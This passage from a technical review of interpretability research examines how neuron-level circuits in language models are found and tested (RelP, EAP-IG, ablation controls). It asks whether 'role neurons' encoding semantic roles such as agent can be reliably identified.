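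About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely when all other neurons took their average values. Averaging those 200 instead removed nearly all of the preference. The model has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so the circuit contains less than 0.05% of them. (It counts a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons could be lower.)

This depended on two choices. First, Arora and colleagues measured neurons after the nonlinear function, as Griffiths and Musolesi did. Circuits made from the coordinates of the blocks' outputs had to be about 100 times as large. Second, they ranked neurons with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a modified gradient. When computing the gradient of $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, for example, RelP treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant. It found better circuits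 than their version of integrated gradients and needed one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

This makes it practical to search for role neurons by causal effect, even in large models. Griffiths and Musolesi's limit of 20 neurons per layer allows up to 240 in GPT-2 Small, which is close to the size of the agreement circuit, but PCA chooses those neurons for their variation rather than their causal effect. Running RelP on role-dependent prompts would show how many of the same neurons it selects. Agreement is a poor test of role because it depends on which noun is the grammatical subject, whatever that noun's role.

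A second experiment shows why researchers still have to test what the top neurons do. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 high-ranking neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups. Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top prediction in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the sixth group, which represented the general concept of a state, had no such effect, although its neurons had high scores and fitting descriptions.

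### The trade-off between consistency and specificity

A circuit for agents should contain mostly the same parts from one sentence to the next, and removing it should impair the model's handling of agents more than its handling of other roles. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The study selected the top 10% of components or neurons for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as those selected for at least half of the examples.

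Consistency is the share of a typical example's selection that belongs to the task circuit. Specificity is the extra accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit instead of another task's. The table gives the median consistency and average specificity under EAP-IG.

| Unit | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Feed-forward neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

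Circuits of whole components were consistent mainly because they contained mostly the same components for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of those were feed-forward blocks. The COMPASS circuits also include most of the feed-forward blocks, so there is strong reason to doubt that they are specific to roles.

A search for role neurons could succeed even though few neurons matter consistently across examples. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons, so 3.9% of the top 10% is still roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons. Ablating the neurons common to many examples also did specific damage. The search should check that the neurons recur across many verbs and nouns, because most of the neurons that matter for one sentence will not matter for the next.

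The exception was a task close to semantic roles, in which the model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the neuron circuit for this task left accuracy unchanged. Earlier research on GPT-2 Small traced the same behaviour to attention heads, so attention may also carry much of the information about who receives something.

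The circuits depended heavily on the ranking method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average component-level Jaccard overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. A role circuit found with one method therefore needs to be checked with another.

### What a role neuron reads

Once researchers have found an important neuron, they can trace what makes it active. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, did this for every feed-forward neuron in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A neuron's input is a sum of contributions from the embeddings, earlier neurons and attention, so they scored each earlier unit $s$ by how much its contribution varies:

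$$\mathcal{R}_{s\to i} = (k_i\cdot u_s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat c_s) .$$

Here $k_i$ is the neuron's input weights, $u_s$ is the earlier unit's output vector and $\hat c_s$ is that unit's activation after normalisation. An earlier neuron can score highly because its output vector matches the input weights well or because its activation varies a lot. For example, a neuron with a match of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.01, which is lower than the 0.0225 for a neuron with a match of only 0.05 and a standard deviation of 3.

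Knittel and Pfister then kept a neuron's top inputs and set the rest to their averages. With 5% of the inputs, they could predict whether a neuron was clearly active, with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers. For a neuron in GPT-2 Small's last layer, 5% is still about 2,150 inputs. When they applied the method to all layers at once, perplexity stayed close to normal at moderate sparsity, whereas removing a random 25% of the inputs did noticeable harm. These results show that the selected inputs are sufficient, but not that each one is necessary.

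The first layer is the most relevant here because it contains four of the nine published role neurons. In that layer, keeping only 1% of the attention inputs did little damage, because the neurons' activity depended largely on the word's own embedding and position, which Knittel and Pfister always kept. A first-layer neuron can receive information about the question or a preceding "by" only through attention. If the custom models work the same way, this result is further evidence that their first-layer role neurons respond mostly to particular words and positions. The formula could test this directly for neuron 41 by comparing the variation it receives from embeddings with that from attention.

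### Whether a group of neurons is unique and transfers

If intervening on a group of neurons changes a model's answer, the model may not need every neuron in the group, and another group may have the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested this by choosing groups of 12 neurons and intervening on all 4,096 subsets of each, in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The results are preliminary because Yavuz used 20 questions for the smallest model and only 10 or 11 for each of the others.

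The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz copied 12 neurons' activations from a run on the simpler question about the main character into a run on the two-step question. This made the model favour answers like "Simba" over answers like "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
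|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Same test with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons needed, at minimum | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Changed questions where two separate subsets each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 changed questions where the right answer had a small lead and 4 of the 13 where it had a large lead, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the data. A model that barely identifies agents may therefore have several interchangeable groups of "agent neurons", so a researcher who finds one group may not have found the only mechanism.

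The groups worked almost as expected on rephrased versions of the same question but had little effect on other questions. A typical group's effect was 1.5 to 1.9 times the right answer's lead on its own question and 0.09 to 0.18 times on others. This would be a serious failure for role neurons, because neurons that affect "the baker" in one sentence but not "the lawyer" in another may encode a fact or a word, but they do not encode the agent role.

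Another experiment found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that the model depended on to answer questions about capital cities, although they carried no detectable information about the particular question. Setting them to zero reduced the lead of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons were nearly constant. Their typical activation was 2.53, and it differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12.

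The same control would be especially useful for roles, because researchers can choose which role the replacement value comes from. The table shows how three invented neurons' activations on "the baker" would change when "the baker" is the agent.

| Neuron | Set to zero | Value from a different agent | Value from a location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 on every agent, 0.1 on other phrases | −2.0 | 0 | −1.9 |
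| 3.0 on every phrase | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 on "baker", 0 on other words | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Zero ablation could make all three neurons look important for agents. Only the first neuron keeps its activation when the replacement comes from another agent and loses it when the replacement comes from a location. If the model uses that neuron for the agent role, the model's answers should follow the same pattern. The replacement phrases should include agents in passive sentences and subjects that are not agents. Otherwise, a neuron that responds to grammatical subjects would also pass this test.
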